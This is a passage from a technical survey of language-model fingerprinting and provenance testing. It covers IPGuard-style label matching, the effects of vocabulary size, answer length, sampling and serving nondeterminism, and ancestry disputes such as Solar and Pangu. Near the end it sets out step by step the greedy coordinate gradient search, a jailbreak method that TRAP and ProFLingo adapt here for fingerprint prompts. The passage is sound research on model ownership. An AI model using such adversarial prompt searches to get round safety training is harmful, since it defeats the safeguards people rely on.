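Shao and colleagues list 22 fingerprinting methods for language models, and their list has almost nothing in common with the earlier lists. Only two entries date from before 2024, and both compare weights. One, by Zheng and colleagues, condenses the weights of a network's early layers by projecting them onto random directions. The other counts identical layers, a method Li and colleagues had used as a comparison for ModelDiff. The list omits ModelDiff itself, IPGuard and every other query-based method from Sun and colleagues' table.

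This is good evidence that the query-based methods did not carry over directly, but weaker evidence that they could not. A list of published methods shows what researchers chose to build, and few people publish failed adaptations.

Shao and colleagues also use different categories, dividing the methods first by the access they require. If the weights are available, a fingerprint can come from the weights themselves, from the activations as the model processes text, or from gradients, which show how a change in each weight would affect the model's error. If the model can only be queried, they divide the methods into targeted and untargeted. A targeted method searches for a prompt that makes the source model give a particular answer, then checks whether the suspect model gives the same answer. An untargeted method sends more general prompts and compares features of the replies, such as which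 short sequences of words recur.

Only four of the 14 query-based methods are targeted, the kind most similar to IPGuard. The other ten look for patterns across many of a model's answers. The closest precedent for these ten in the earlier survey is probably FPNet, which looks for traces that image generators leave in their pictures and uses no probes.

Researchers' opinion of weight comparison has reversed. In 2023, Sun and colleagues gave it little space because it needs access to the suspect model's weights, requires both models to have the same structure and, in their view, fails after slight changes to the weights. Li and colleagues' poor results with identical layers seemed to support them. Shao and colleagues, however, concluded from their benchmark that static weights provide the most robust fingerprints. Opinion has changed partly because developers now publish the weights of many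 language models, so a comparison that was once impractical is often possible.

Tests must also survive more kinds of changes now. The early surveys covered pruning, fine-tuning and extraction. Shao and colleagues add measures that leave the weights unchanged, such as hidden instructions to the model or documents that the service retrieves before answering. They also raise the case of several models working together, where the traits of one stolen model may be hard to find in the combined answer.

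Some ideas carried over in a new form, including the use of timing. Dong and colleagues identified networks by how long they took to answer, using inputs chosen to keep the source model from stopping early. Shao and colleagues describe recent work that measures the pauses between a language model's tokens in encrypted network traffic. This method does not compare text, so paraphrasing an answer should not hide the model's timing, though the hardware and network connection can affect it.

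Among other recent surveys, the one by Xu et al. covers both implanted marks and intrinsic traits, while the one by Zhao et al. starts with model extraction and the defences against it.

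## How a very large output space breaks label matching

A language model's large output space may explain why a method such as IPGuard fails on it. The term "large output space" covers three separate things: the size of the vocabulary, the length of the answers and the many ways to word one meaning. Long answers and varied wording seriously weaken label matching. A large vocabulary does much less harm and in some respects helps.

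Zhao et al. name the very large output space as a likely difficulty, but other researchers who work on language models point to different ones. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) lists discrete prompts, token-by-token generation and the many ways to phrase one answer. Shao et al. name random generation and the many changes developers make to a model before deploying it, neither of which was a difficulty with classifiers. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) is more hopeful, and cites IPGuard and its successors as reasons to compare richer behaviour than identical labels.

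### Vocabulary size

IPGuard places its probes where two labels nearly tie. With c labels, c(c − 1)/2 pairs could tie, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of c.

| Possible answers | Number of answers | Number of pairs | Largest share of pairs that 100 probes can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 labels | 10 | 45 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 labels | 100 | 4,950 | 2% |
| ImageNet labels | 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.02% |
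| Single tokens | 50,000 | about 1.25 billion | 0.000008% |
| Answers of 20 tokens | about 10⁹⁴ | about 5 × 10¹⁸⁷ | practically 0 |

Cao and colleagues vary the starting images and labels so that their probes cover the boundary well. With ten labels, 100 probes are enough to cover every pair of labels twice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 100 probes cover only one in every 12.5 million pairs, so they cannot cover the boundary.

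The owner only wants to estimate the matching rate, so a fingerprint doesn't need to cover the boundary. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of probes. If a copy would match on 90% of all the probes the search could produce, a random sample of 100 gives an estimate with a typical error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 0.03, whether the model chooses among ten answers or 50,000. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

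IPGuard's results support this. On ImageNet, it had only one probe for every 5,000 pairs of labels, yet it separated copies from independent models as clearly as it did with ten labels. False matches also became less likely. In the fairest comparison, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the highest matching rate of an independent model fell from 0.09 to 0.02, although the photographs and networks also changed.

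Random guesses should agree less often as the number of possible answers grows, from one probe in ten with ten labels to one in 50,000 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

The fast gradient sign method, a cruder attack that Cao and colleagues also tried, shows a possible drawback of having more labels. As the number of labels rose, its highest matching rate for an independent model fell from 0.78 to 0.36 to 0.32, which made false matches rarer. But its lowest rate for a derivative also fell, from 0.74 to 0.48 to 0.00, so some derivatives became unrecognisable. IPGuard, whose margin k the experimenters had tuned, did not have this problem.

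A large vocabulary can also make a model's raw scores, called logits, more distinctive. A language model computes its logits by multiplying an internal vector of h numbers by a fixed matrix, so the list of logits, one per token, can vary in at most h independent directions. For Google's Gemma, h is 2,048 and the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, according to *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2024). There are so many ways to choose 2,048 directions in a space of 256,000 dimensions that two separately trained models should never share a set. Comparing these directions requires logits, so it can't help an owner who sees only text.

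### Matching a single token

The most direct way to test the effect of vocabulary size is to keep the whole vocabulary but compare only one token per answer. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, did this with short, random prompts. They call the share of prompts on which two models f and g produce the same next token μ:

μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

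T is the number of prompts, and the bracket equals 1 when the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. This is IPGuard's matching rate, with prompts in place of altered photographs.

Independent models agree on some of these tokens far more often than one time in 50,000. For example, almost any model will continue "To be or not to" with "be". Nikolić and colleagues avoid such predictable prompts, but some coincidental agreement remains. They don't think a fixed threshold can allow for it, so they compare the suspect with several control models known not to be its ancestors. The suspect counts as a derivative only if it agrees with the source model significantly more often than with every control.

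Suppose a suspect model agrees with the source model on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 48%. In the standard test for comparing two proportions, this gap is about 6.3 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A gap between 50% and 48% would be less than one standard error and would not be statistically significant. When there are many controls, Nikolić and colleagues use a stricter threshold for each comparison to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

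They tested more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. They recognised 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the matches they reported were correct. Plain exact matching therefore works reasonably well with a full vocabulary when the answer is one token long. However, the models were small by current standards, and nobody had tried to disguise them. The 5–10% of reported matches that were false would also be too many to support an accusation without further evidence.

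Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, also treat the first token as the answer of a classifier with one label per vocabulary entry. They adapted IPGuard by using its loss function to search for prompts instead of images, and tested the result on Llama-3-8B. The method matched none of 90 derivatives with further training and none of 24 quantised ones, and it made no false matches. The results were the same for a second source model, Mistral-7B.

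Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to IPGuard's loss, which they say ignores robustness. That explanation is incomplete, because the loss includes a margin, k, to provide robustness. A more specific weakness is that the loss only stops each other label from outscoring the chosen pair, without limiting the combined probability of all the other labels. This hardly matters with ten labels but can matter a great deal with 50,000.

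Suppose the target label has a logit of 5 and every other label has a logit of 0. The target ranks first however many other labels there are, but its probability falls as their number grows.

| Number of labels | Probability of the target label |
|---|---|
| 10 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 50,000 | 0.3% |

A test based on the top label would show no difference. Hu and colleagues, however, sampled the first output token 100 times and counted which of the two chosen tokens appeared more often. A token with a probability of 0.3% would usually not appear. If neither token appears, their rule selects the first of the pair, whether the model is a derivative or independent. This would explain why the adapted IPGuard produced neither correct nor false matches, although a badly chosen margin or a failed search could have the same effect.

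Their own method penalises the combined weight of all the other tokens. It recognised 94.4% of the derivatives that had been trained further and 83.3% of the quantised ones, with no false matches. The vocabulary therefore caused a problem for IPGuard's loss that a different loss could fix.

Most token pairs also make poor probes, so their huge number matters less than it seems. In a version of the test that reads token probabilities, recognition of the further-trained derivatives fell from 95.6% to 80.0% when Hu and colleagues drew both tokens at random from the vocabulary. They explain that one token in a random pair is often so much more probable than the other that no prompt makes the two nearly equally probable. Their better results came from pairs of similar words, such as two animals or two colours. They used 20 categories of 20 words, which allow at most 3,800 pairs, and 300 of these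 were enough.

A large vocabulary also does not guarantee uniqueness. In another variant, Hu and colleagues searched for prompts that favoured a single target token, without a second token for comparison. This variant recognised 98.9% of derivatives but wrongly matched 86.3% of the other models. The figure of one in 50,000 holds only if models' answers are independent, but a prompt strong enough to make one model produce a word will often make another model produce it too.

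### Answer length

Exact matching becomes much harder when the answer is longer than one token. Suppose a derivative and its source model choose the same next token with probability p whenever the preceding text is the same. If p is constant across steps and independent of earlier ones, an answer of n tokens matches exactly with probability pⁿ.

| Agreement per token | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
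|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |

The last row could be an independent model. As answers get longer, its exact matches disappear long before the derivative's, so longer answers improve uniqueness but reduce robustness. At 0.99 per-token agreement, a derivative would match on about 37 of 100 probes with 100-token answers, and the independent model would match on none. A threshold of 0.1 would still separate them, though the thresholds that suit IPGuard would not. At 0.95, the derivative would match on fewer than one probe in 100 on average, and more than half of such derivatives would match on none, just as an unrelated model would.

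Some intermediate length therefore works best. If per-token agreement is 0.95 for the derivative and 0.50 for the independent model, the gap is widest at four tokens, where the derivative matches on 81% of probes and the independent model on 6%. That gap is 75 points, compared with 45 for a single token. Nikolić and colleagues mention comparing several tokens in a row as a possible extension, but they found that one token gave enough information.

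The calculation treats a 100-token answer as a failure after a single mismatch, even if the other 99 tokens agree. This is less strict than it may seem, because a language model chooses each token based on everything it has written so far, so one different token can change the rest of the answer. If the source model begins an answer with "The Romans" and a copy begins with "Roman engineers", the copy has to continue a different sentence. It may give the same facts in another order, or include different ones. Even the words that both answers share will often be in different positions, so comparing token 50 with token 50 no longer means much.

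Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured agreement without this knock-on effect. They generated answers to 15 prompts with Qwen3-8B, always taking the most probable token. They then gave the same text to a quantised copy that used an average of 5.7 bits per weight instead of 16. At each position they recorded which token the copy would have chosen next, but always continued with the original model's token.

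The two models agreed on 6,407 of 6,531 tokens, or 98.1%. Agreement on individual prompts ranged from 96.1% for an explanation of mRNA vaccines to 99.6% for a cookie recipe. The disagreements were spread fairly evenly through the answers. Helcig and colleagues describe them as minor changes of style, such as a synonym or different punctuation, and found none that changed a fact.

This copy is excellent by most standards, but it would fail an exact match on every prompt. Even the cookie recipe contained one disagreement in 268 tokens. If the copy had written freely, its text would have matched up to that token and differed from there on. The other 14 answers would also have diverged at their first disagreement. The formula gives a similar result, since 98.1% agreement per token and an average length of 435 tokens imply that about 0.02% of answers should match.

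Stronger compression lowers agreement further. Helcig and colleagues also measured how much next-token probability a quantised model shares with the original. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was at least 0.99 at about 5.6 bits, but only 0.94 to 0.96 with uniform 4-bit weights. The overlap compares probabilities rather than top choices, so it cannot be converted exactly to the figures in the table above.

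### When an unmodified copy diverges

Even an unaltered copy can fail label matching. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in BF16 and FP16. Both formats store each number in 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of values with fewer significant digits. Operators often choose one or the other by default, so an owner and a suspect service could easily use different formats.

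The researchers used greedy decoding, the same processor and a limit of 256 tokens. For the small model TinyLlama, the two formats produced identical text on 41 of 100 maths problems. On two sets of programming tasks, the figures were 36 and 30. Across six models, between 49% and 100% of answers differed. Rounding caused the differences, since the text was always identical when a run was repeated in the same format or when both copies ran at 32-bit precision.

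The answers that diverged usually did so early. The median position of the first different token was between 34 and 50 for most models, and 44% of the divergences came within the first 30 tokens. The text after that token could differ considerably. Of TinyLlama's 59 mismatched pairs of maths answers, 24 had different lengths, and in one pair the difference was 236 tokens.

The cause is the same kind of near-tie that IPGuard looks for. Write z(v) for the logit of token v in one format and Δz(v) for the change in that logit when the format changes. Token v overtakes the original winner w when

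Δz(v) − Δz(w) > z(w) − z(v)

In words, the change must favour v by more than w's original lead. In TinyLlama the typical change to a logit was only about 0.026, so a lead of 2 or 3 was very unlikely to be overturned. But 30 of the 59 divergences began at an exact tie in the BF16 scores. Leads below 0.001 occurred at 0.7–1.4% of all steps, so a 256-token answer contains about two to four of them.

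An image classifier makes one decision per probe, and the owner of an IPGuard fingerprint can set the margin between the top two labels. A language model chooses hundreds of tokens in a long answer, and the owner controls the margin for very few of them. A different token at any one step can change the rest of the answer.

These measurements also show that the pⁿ formula is too simple, because disagreements concentrate at near-ties and some prompts produce more near-ties than others. Suppose that agreement per token is 1.00 on half the prompts and 0.98 on the rest. The average is 0.99, but 57% of 100-token answers match exactly, not the 37% that the formula gives for that average. An owner could exploit this by keeping only prompts on which the source model is confident throughout its answer, but other good models may be confident of the same text.

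Shortening the answer usually helps, but with Qwen2.5-7B, the two formats disagreed on the first token for every prompt. Du and colleagues present this as an extreme case and suspect that it comes from how the model handled low-precision numbers during training.

Neither study fine-tuned the models. Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's answers, unlike quantisation or a change of number format, so a fine-tuned copy will probably diverge sooner, especially on the kind of prompt its new training covered. Nikolić and colleagues' results show that most fine-tuned copies still agree with the original on the next token enough to be recognised, but they don't show how long a passage would stay identical.

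### Many wordings of one meaning

A classifier that recognises a cat returns the label "cat" and nothing else. A language model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra", "It's Canberra." or "The capital of Australia is Canberra." An exact comparison treats these as three different answers. The problem remains even when replies are limited to one word. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) sets this limit but still has to ignore capitalisation, strip punctuation and convert between systems of digits before comparing replies.

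The obvious solution is to compare meanings or results instead of exact text. Du and colleagues' experiments show how much this helps to recognise a copy. On the maths problems, TinyLlama's final answers agreed 58% of the time, compared with 41% for the full text. Only 26.2% of the programs that Qwen2.5-3B wrote were identical, but the two versions either both passed or both failed the tests on 97.6% of the tasks.

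An independent model may pass the looser comparison too. If two models each solve a share a of the tasks, they must agree on passing or failing at least 2a − 1 of them. For models that solve half the tasks, as Qwen2.5-3B roughly did, this minimum is zero, so an agreement of 97.6% would still be informative. For models that solve 95%, the minimum is 90%, and the actual agreement is probably higher because a task that one good model fails tends to be hard for the other. The comparison therefore becomes less able to distinguish a copy from an independent model as models improve.

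Comparing answers by meaning has the same weakness on factual questions. Every competent model will name Canberra as the capital of Australia, so a measure that ignores wording will score them all as perfect matches. Nikolić and colleagues warn of a similar effect in specialised fields such as medical diagnosis, where two independent models may give very similar answers. IPGuard's probes avoided this problem for classifiers, but comparing meaning instead of exact text can bring it back.

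Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that looser comparisons cause false matches. They tested LLMmap, which identifies models by features of wording and style, with Llama-3-8B as the source model. It recognised 78.9% of the derivatives with further training and wrongly matched 8.2% of the other models. On quantised models it recognised 33.3% and wrongly matched 56.3%. LLMmap was a competing method in these tests and is meant to identify which known model a service uses, so the figures may understate how well it does that task. They do show that a comparison that tolerates different wording can still miss derivatives and wrongly match other models.

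Comparing mistakes can keep some tolerance without rewarding correct answers. A maths problem usually has one right answer and an unlimited number of wrong ones, so two models are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance. TinyLlama's results fit this idea. It solved only 2.3% of the maths problems in a separate run with a plainer prompt, so most of the final answers that its two versions shared were probably wrong. Xu and colleagues' ErrorTrace method relies on similar reasoning, that recurring errors in particular subjects often identify a model better than its correct answers do. The misclassified images that worked so well for fingerprinting classifiers are a clear precedent.

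Another way is to use prompts that have no single right answer. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses incomplete sentences that could continue in several valid ways. It compares the next tokens both directly and by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. Independent models can differ more on such prompts than on questions of fact.

But a derivative can also more easily diverge from its source on an open question. If several continuations are almost equally good, their logits are close together, and a small change to the weights can put a different one first. So the prompts on which independent models are least likely to agree by accident are often the ones on which a real copy is least stable. Cao and colleagues could manage this conflict by choosing a margin for each probe. An owner who uses ordinary prompts has to accept whatever margin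 the source model has, or search for prompts with a better one.

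## Random sampling, deployment settings and shared ancestry

A model and its exact copy can give different answers, even when the answers are one word long. Shao and colleagues attribute this to random sampling and changes made before deployment, not to the size of the output space. Shared ancestry among language models also makes fingerprinting harder.

### Sampling and temperature

A service that samples its tokens usually sets a temperature T, which divides every logit before softmax:

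pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A lower temperature T concentrates more of the probability on the most likely token. By convention, T = 0 means greedy decoding.

Suppose the source model gives three possible next words the logits 2, 1 and 0. An exact copy has the same logits, while an independent model has the logits 1, 2 and 0, so the second word is its most likely. If the owner draws one word from the source model and one from the suspect, the words match with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of word i under the source and the suspect.

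| Temperature | Source model's probabilities | Exact copy matches | Independent model matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 77% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 51% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 39% | 35% |

At a temperature of 1, the exact copy fails on about half the prompts. The owner can improve the test by using the source model's most probable word instead of sampling one. The copy then matches 67% of the time and the independent model 24%. The owner can't remove the randomness in the suspect model's output unless the service lets customers set the temperature.

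More queries also help. If 1,000 prompts all behaved like the one in the table, the gap would be about eight standard errors at a temperature of 1, which is easily enough to detect, but less than two at a temperature of 2. For one-word answers, the test therefore still works under moderate sampling but needs more queries. Sampling disrupts exact matching of longer answers far more, because even an exact copy would match ten such words in a row only about 0.1% of the time at a temperature of 1.

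### Why temperature zero may still vary

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but a real service may still give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

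Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes most of the variation in results to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The same batch always gives the same results, but a customer can't control what other customers send. This differs from a common explanation, which is that a graphics processor works on many parts of a sum at once and the parts finish in an unpredictable order.

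The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the next, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two randomly chosen answers would be identical at most 8% of the time. An owner who compared full answers would usually fail to match the model with itself, but comparing only the first word, or even the first 100 tokens, would have worked every time. For short probes, rounding is therefore a much smaller problem than sampling, as long as the most likely token is clearly more likely than the next.

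*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the processors can also change the answers. The effect was especially large in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with a fixed seed, the number that makes random draws repeatable. Across thousands of answers, differences still occurred, but only at a small number of token positions.

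Operators can eliminate this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds, or about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to 34.35%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore treats exact repeatability as an engineering problem that developers can solve. But the suspect service's operator would have to accept the slowdown, and someone hiding a copied model has no reason to make the owner's test easier.

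### What a service adds around the model

A typical image classification service resizes a photograph, passes it to the model and returns the label. The owner knows almost exactly what the model receives. A language model service usually does more, which can be written as

answer = g(M(t(s, d, x)))

Here x is the owner's prompt and M is the model. The system prompt s contains the operator's standing instructions, and d stands for any documents the service retrieves to help with the answer. The chat template t combines s, d and x into one text and marks where each speaker's turn begins. The output filter g may block or rewrite the reply. The owner chooses only x, while the operator can change s, d, t and g without changing the model's weights.

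Suppose the owner's probe is "Name a bird" and the source model answers "robin". A travel company uses an exact copy with a system prompt about holidays in Iceland, and its service answers "puffin". A retrieved page about penguins could also change the answer. The wrong chat template gives the model text in a format it wasn't trained on, which can shift its probabilities. If the service has a filter that allows only travel advice, the owner may get a refusal.

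Such differences arise even when nobody is trying to disguise the model. *Verifying LLM Inference* notes that the same open model has performed differently at different providers, which is consistent with differences in templates, quantisation and serving software. A system prompt is a normal part of the product, unlike the interference by pirates discussed in the early surveys.

A probe near a tie is particularly fragile because the extra text changes the logits before the model chooses its first token. The surrounding text could also make unrelated models look alike. If two services give their models the same instructions and documents, both may answer "puffin".

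An operator who does want to hide a copy has further options. Shao and colleagues describe work in which a second language model paraphrases the answers. They also report that Nasery and colleagues found four weaknesses in query-based fingerprints. Two of these are that the queries look unnatural, which could help a service recognise and block them, and that some tests require the expected answer word for word.

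None of this affects a comparison of weights. In Shao and colleagues' tests, changes to the weights weakened query-based methods more than deployment settings did.

### What "derived from" means when models share ancestors

Training a large language model is so expensive that many developers start from existing weights. Liu and colleagues cite a reported cost of more than $100 million for GPT-4. Shao and colleagues call a base model and all its derivatives a "model lineage".

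This borrowing is international. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI has accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

Suppose companies A and B each fine-tune the same open base model. Neither has used the other's model, but most of the two models' weights are nearly the same. A fingerprint test may correctly report that the models are related, but this would not prove that B copied A. To prove copying, A would have to show that B's model shares something A added to the base model. One way is to include the base model among the controls in a test like that of Nikolić and colleagues, which requires the suspect model to agree with the source model more than with any control.

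Merging and distillation make ancestry harder to define. If a developer averages the weights of five models equally, each contributes a fifth. Shao and colleagues' definition requires a derivative to inherit a "substantial portion" of the source model's parameters, and it isn't obvious whether a fifth is enough. If a developer instead trains model C on model D's answers, much of the new behaviour comes from D, but a comparison of weights would identify only C.

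In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) avoid some of this ambiguity by asking only whether two models' weights are related. They call this relation homology and distinguish it from homogeneity, which is similarity between outputs. The table compares homology with this report's definition of a derivative.

| Relationship between two models | Related weights | One is a derivative of the other |
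|---|---|---|
| One is a fine-tuned copy of the other | Yes | Yes |
| One started from random weights and learned from the other's answers | No | Yes |
| Both are fine-tuned from the same base model | Yes | No |
| Separate training from the same random starting weights | Yes | No |
| Separate training on the same data from different starting weights | No | No |

The two columns disagree in the three middle rows, so a test of weights alone can't settle every dispute.

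### Too few independent models

An owner also needs independent models to set the threshold for a match. Cao and colleagues trained 50 for CIFAR-10, but the owner of a large language model can't do that. There are plenty of public language models, but many are related to one another. Shao and colleagues' benchmark has 149 models built on seven base models, so for any one source, roughly 128 of them come from only six other families.

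Suppose a test finds no match for any of the 128 models. If these were 128 independent trials, the owner could be 95% confident that the true rate of false matches was below 2.3%. But models in the same family may tend to pass or fail together. If all the models in each family always gave the same result, the owner would have only six independent trials, and the upper limit would rise to 39%. Even six may be too many, because the seven base models include two from the Qwen series and two from the Llama series.

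Models with no common ancestor can still behave alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examines this similarity in answers to open-ended prompts, and Zhang and Goldstein argue that such findings may limit the use of query-based tests for detecting related weights. Developers also don't always disclose a base model, as Cursor's launch of Composer 2 showed. If an owner unknowingly includes a derivative among the independent models used to set the threshold, its high score may raise the threshold enough that the test misses other copies.

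Zhang and Goldstein's own method replaces the sample of independent models with a calculation. A language model stores an embedding of d numbers for each token. Two models trained from different random starts arrange these numbers along unrelated axes, so the rotation that best aligns their embeddings should look random. In related models, the axes should still correspond, perhaps in a different order. The method finds the best rotation and the reordering closest to it, and measures their overlap t, which can be at most d. It then estimates the probability of so large an overlap by chance as

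p = d! × exp(−t² / 2)

The factor d! allows for all possible reorderings. With d = 4,096, p falls below 0.01 once t exceeds about 245, or 6% of the maximum. Using p removes the need to choose a threshold from a handful of model families, but the method requires the suspect model's weights. It also can't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third.

### Choosing from a list of known models

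Some query-based methods try to identify which known model a service is running. Shao and colleagues describe several that train a classifier on the replies of known models and then use it to label a new service. LLMmap is one example. This task resembles Maho and colleagues' easier setting, in which the suspect was one of the known models.

A classifier like this always divides all its probability among the models on its list. Suppose the list contains A, B and C, but the service runs an unlisted model, D. If D's replies score 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, softmax gives A a probability of 67%, although the correct answer is "none of these". The method could reject replies that aren't close enough to any listed model, but it would need a threshold and independent models to set it.

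A short list can still be useful because the market has so few base models. Shao and colleagues point out that this concentration helps attackers, who can identify the open model behind a service, download it and prepare an attack offline. An owner usually needs to know whether a service copied a specific model. If A is an open base model, learning that the service resembles A doesn't show whether the service copied the owner's private fine-tuned version of A.

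### Two disputes over a released model

A similarity score can be badly misleading without independent models for comparison, as a dispute in South Korea showed in January 2026. The company Upstage had released Solar Open 100B as part of a government project that required teams to train their models from scratch. On 1 January, Seokhyun Ko, the chief executive of Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he based the claim on a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer.

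Upstage held a public verification session the next day. Its chief executive, Sunghoon Kim, disclosed training logs and checkpoints, Digital Today reported. Kim said a developer training a model from scratch can borrow architectural ideas or the style of code for running a model, but cannot reuse another model's trained weights. Kim also argued that LayerNorm parameters would look similar in any two language models.

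The measure was cosine similarity. LayerNorm values are mostly positive and often close together, so nearly all lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the invented lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before computing cosine similarity gives the Pearson correlation, which is −1 here.

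Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction to the company's earlier analysis. It added Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE as an independent model and INTELLECT-3 as a known derivative of GLM.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and its derivative INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

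Solar's cosine similarity to GLM was lower than the independent model's. Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking the claim further. The new analysis removes the original evidence of copying, but Sionic AI cautions that LayerNorm alone isn't enough to establish whether copying occurred, since it accounts for less than 0.0002% of the parameters. Upstage's training records are stronger evidence of independent development because they cover how the company made the whole model.

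The earlier dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is harder to judge because the accusers did use comparison models. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, posted by HonestAGI, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the attention parameters vary within each layer, then compared how this spread changes from layer to layer in different models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among 12 models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

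Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had expanded the model into a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. As a check, they examined a Qwen model whose upcycling was documented and found that it had kept much of its original pattern. According to Zhang (2025), they also cited a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code.

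Reuters reported that Huawei's laboratory, in its denial, said it had built Pangu on its own Ascend chips and not by "incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The laboratory also said it followed open-source licence requirements.

The correlation is much better evidence than the first Solar comparison, but 12 models are a small sample, and several came from the same families. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so a high score doesn't have one clear meaning. The copyright notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, but Huawei could have done so and still trained the weights from scratch.

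## Rebuilding a small set of answers for language models

An owner who sees only a model's text output can still use ideas from classifier fingerprinting by asking questions that allow few answers, such as a four-digit number or one of two words. The owner can then count matches or compare frequencies, much as with a classifier's labels. Most of these methods also have to search for prompts that the source model answers differently from unrelated models, and searching over text is harder than searching over images.

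### Why ordinary short questions fail

The simplest way to identify a model with a short question is to ask its name, but *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) found the answers unreliable. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat named themselves correctly, but OpenChat 3.5 gave its name as GPT-4. Some models probably learned the wrong name when their developers fine-tuned them on another model's answers. The operator can also change the name with a system prompt, and one such prompt made GPT-4 Turbo identify itself as Claude.

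Gubri and colleagues then asked models for a random string of four digits. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B always answered 1234, so the answer was not unique to one model. Llama-2-13B-chat always answered 4529 with its default system prompt but gave a different number with another system prompt, so its answer was not robust.

TRAP therefore adds a string of tokens to the question. The owner chooses a number at random and searches for a string that makes the source model answer with it. Other models should still answer with a number, but the string should not steer them to the chosen one.

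### Searching one token at a time

A search over images can change every pixel slightly, but a search over text has to replace whole tokens. With 32 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible strings, far too many to try them all.

Most of these methods use greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that researchers first developed for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProFLingo*, use a close variant to make a model answer simple questions wrongly. For example, they want the source model to answer "Where does the sun rise?" with "The sun rises in the north." The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to this whole answer, so a lower loss makes the answer more likely. The search works as follows:

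1. Put 32 random tokens in front of the question.
2. Run the source model and calculate the loss.
3. Write each of the 32 tokens as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with 1 for the token in use and 0 for the rest. The gradient of the loss with respect to these entries estimates the effect of each possible replacement.
4. At each position, take the 128 most promising replacements and pick 16 of them at random.
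5. Run the model on each altered prompt, up to 512 in all, and keep the replacement with the lowest loss. Add replacements at other positions for as long as the loss keeps falling.
6. Repeat from step 2, for 256 rounds in total.

Step 5 is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 5.0 and the search considers three replacements for the same token.

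| Replacement | Loss predicted from the gradient | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| "ing" | 3.0 | 5.4 |
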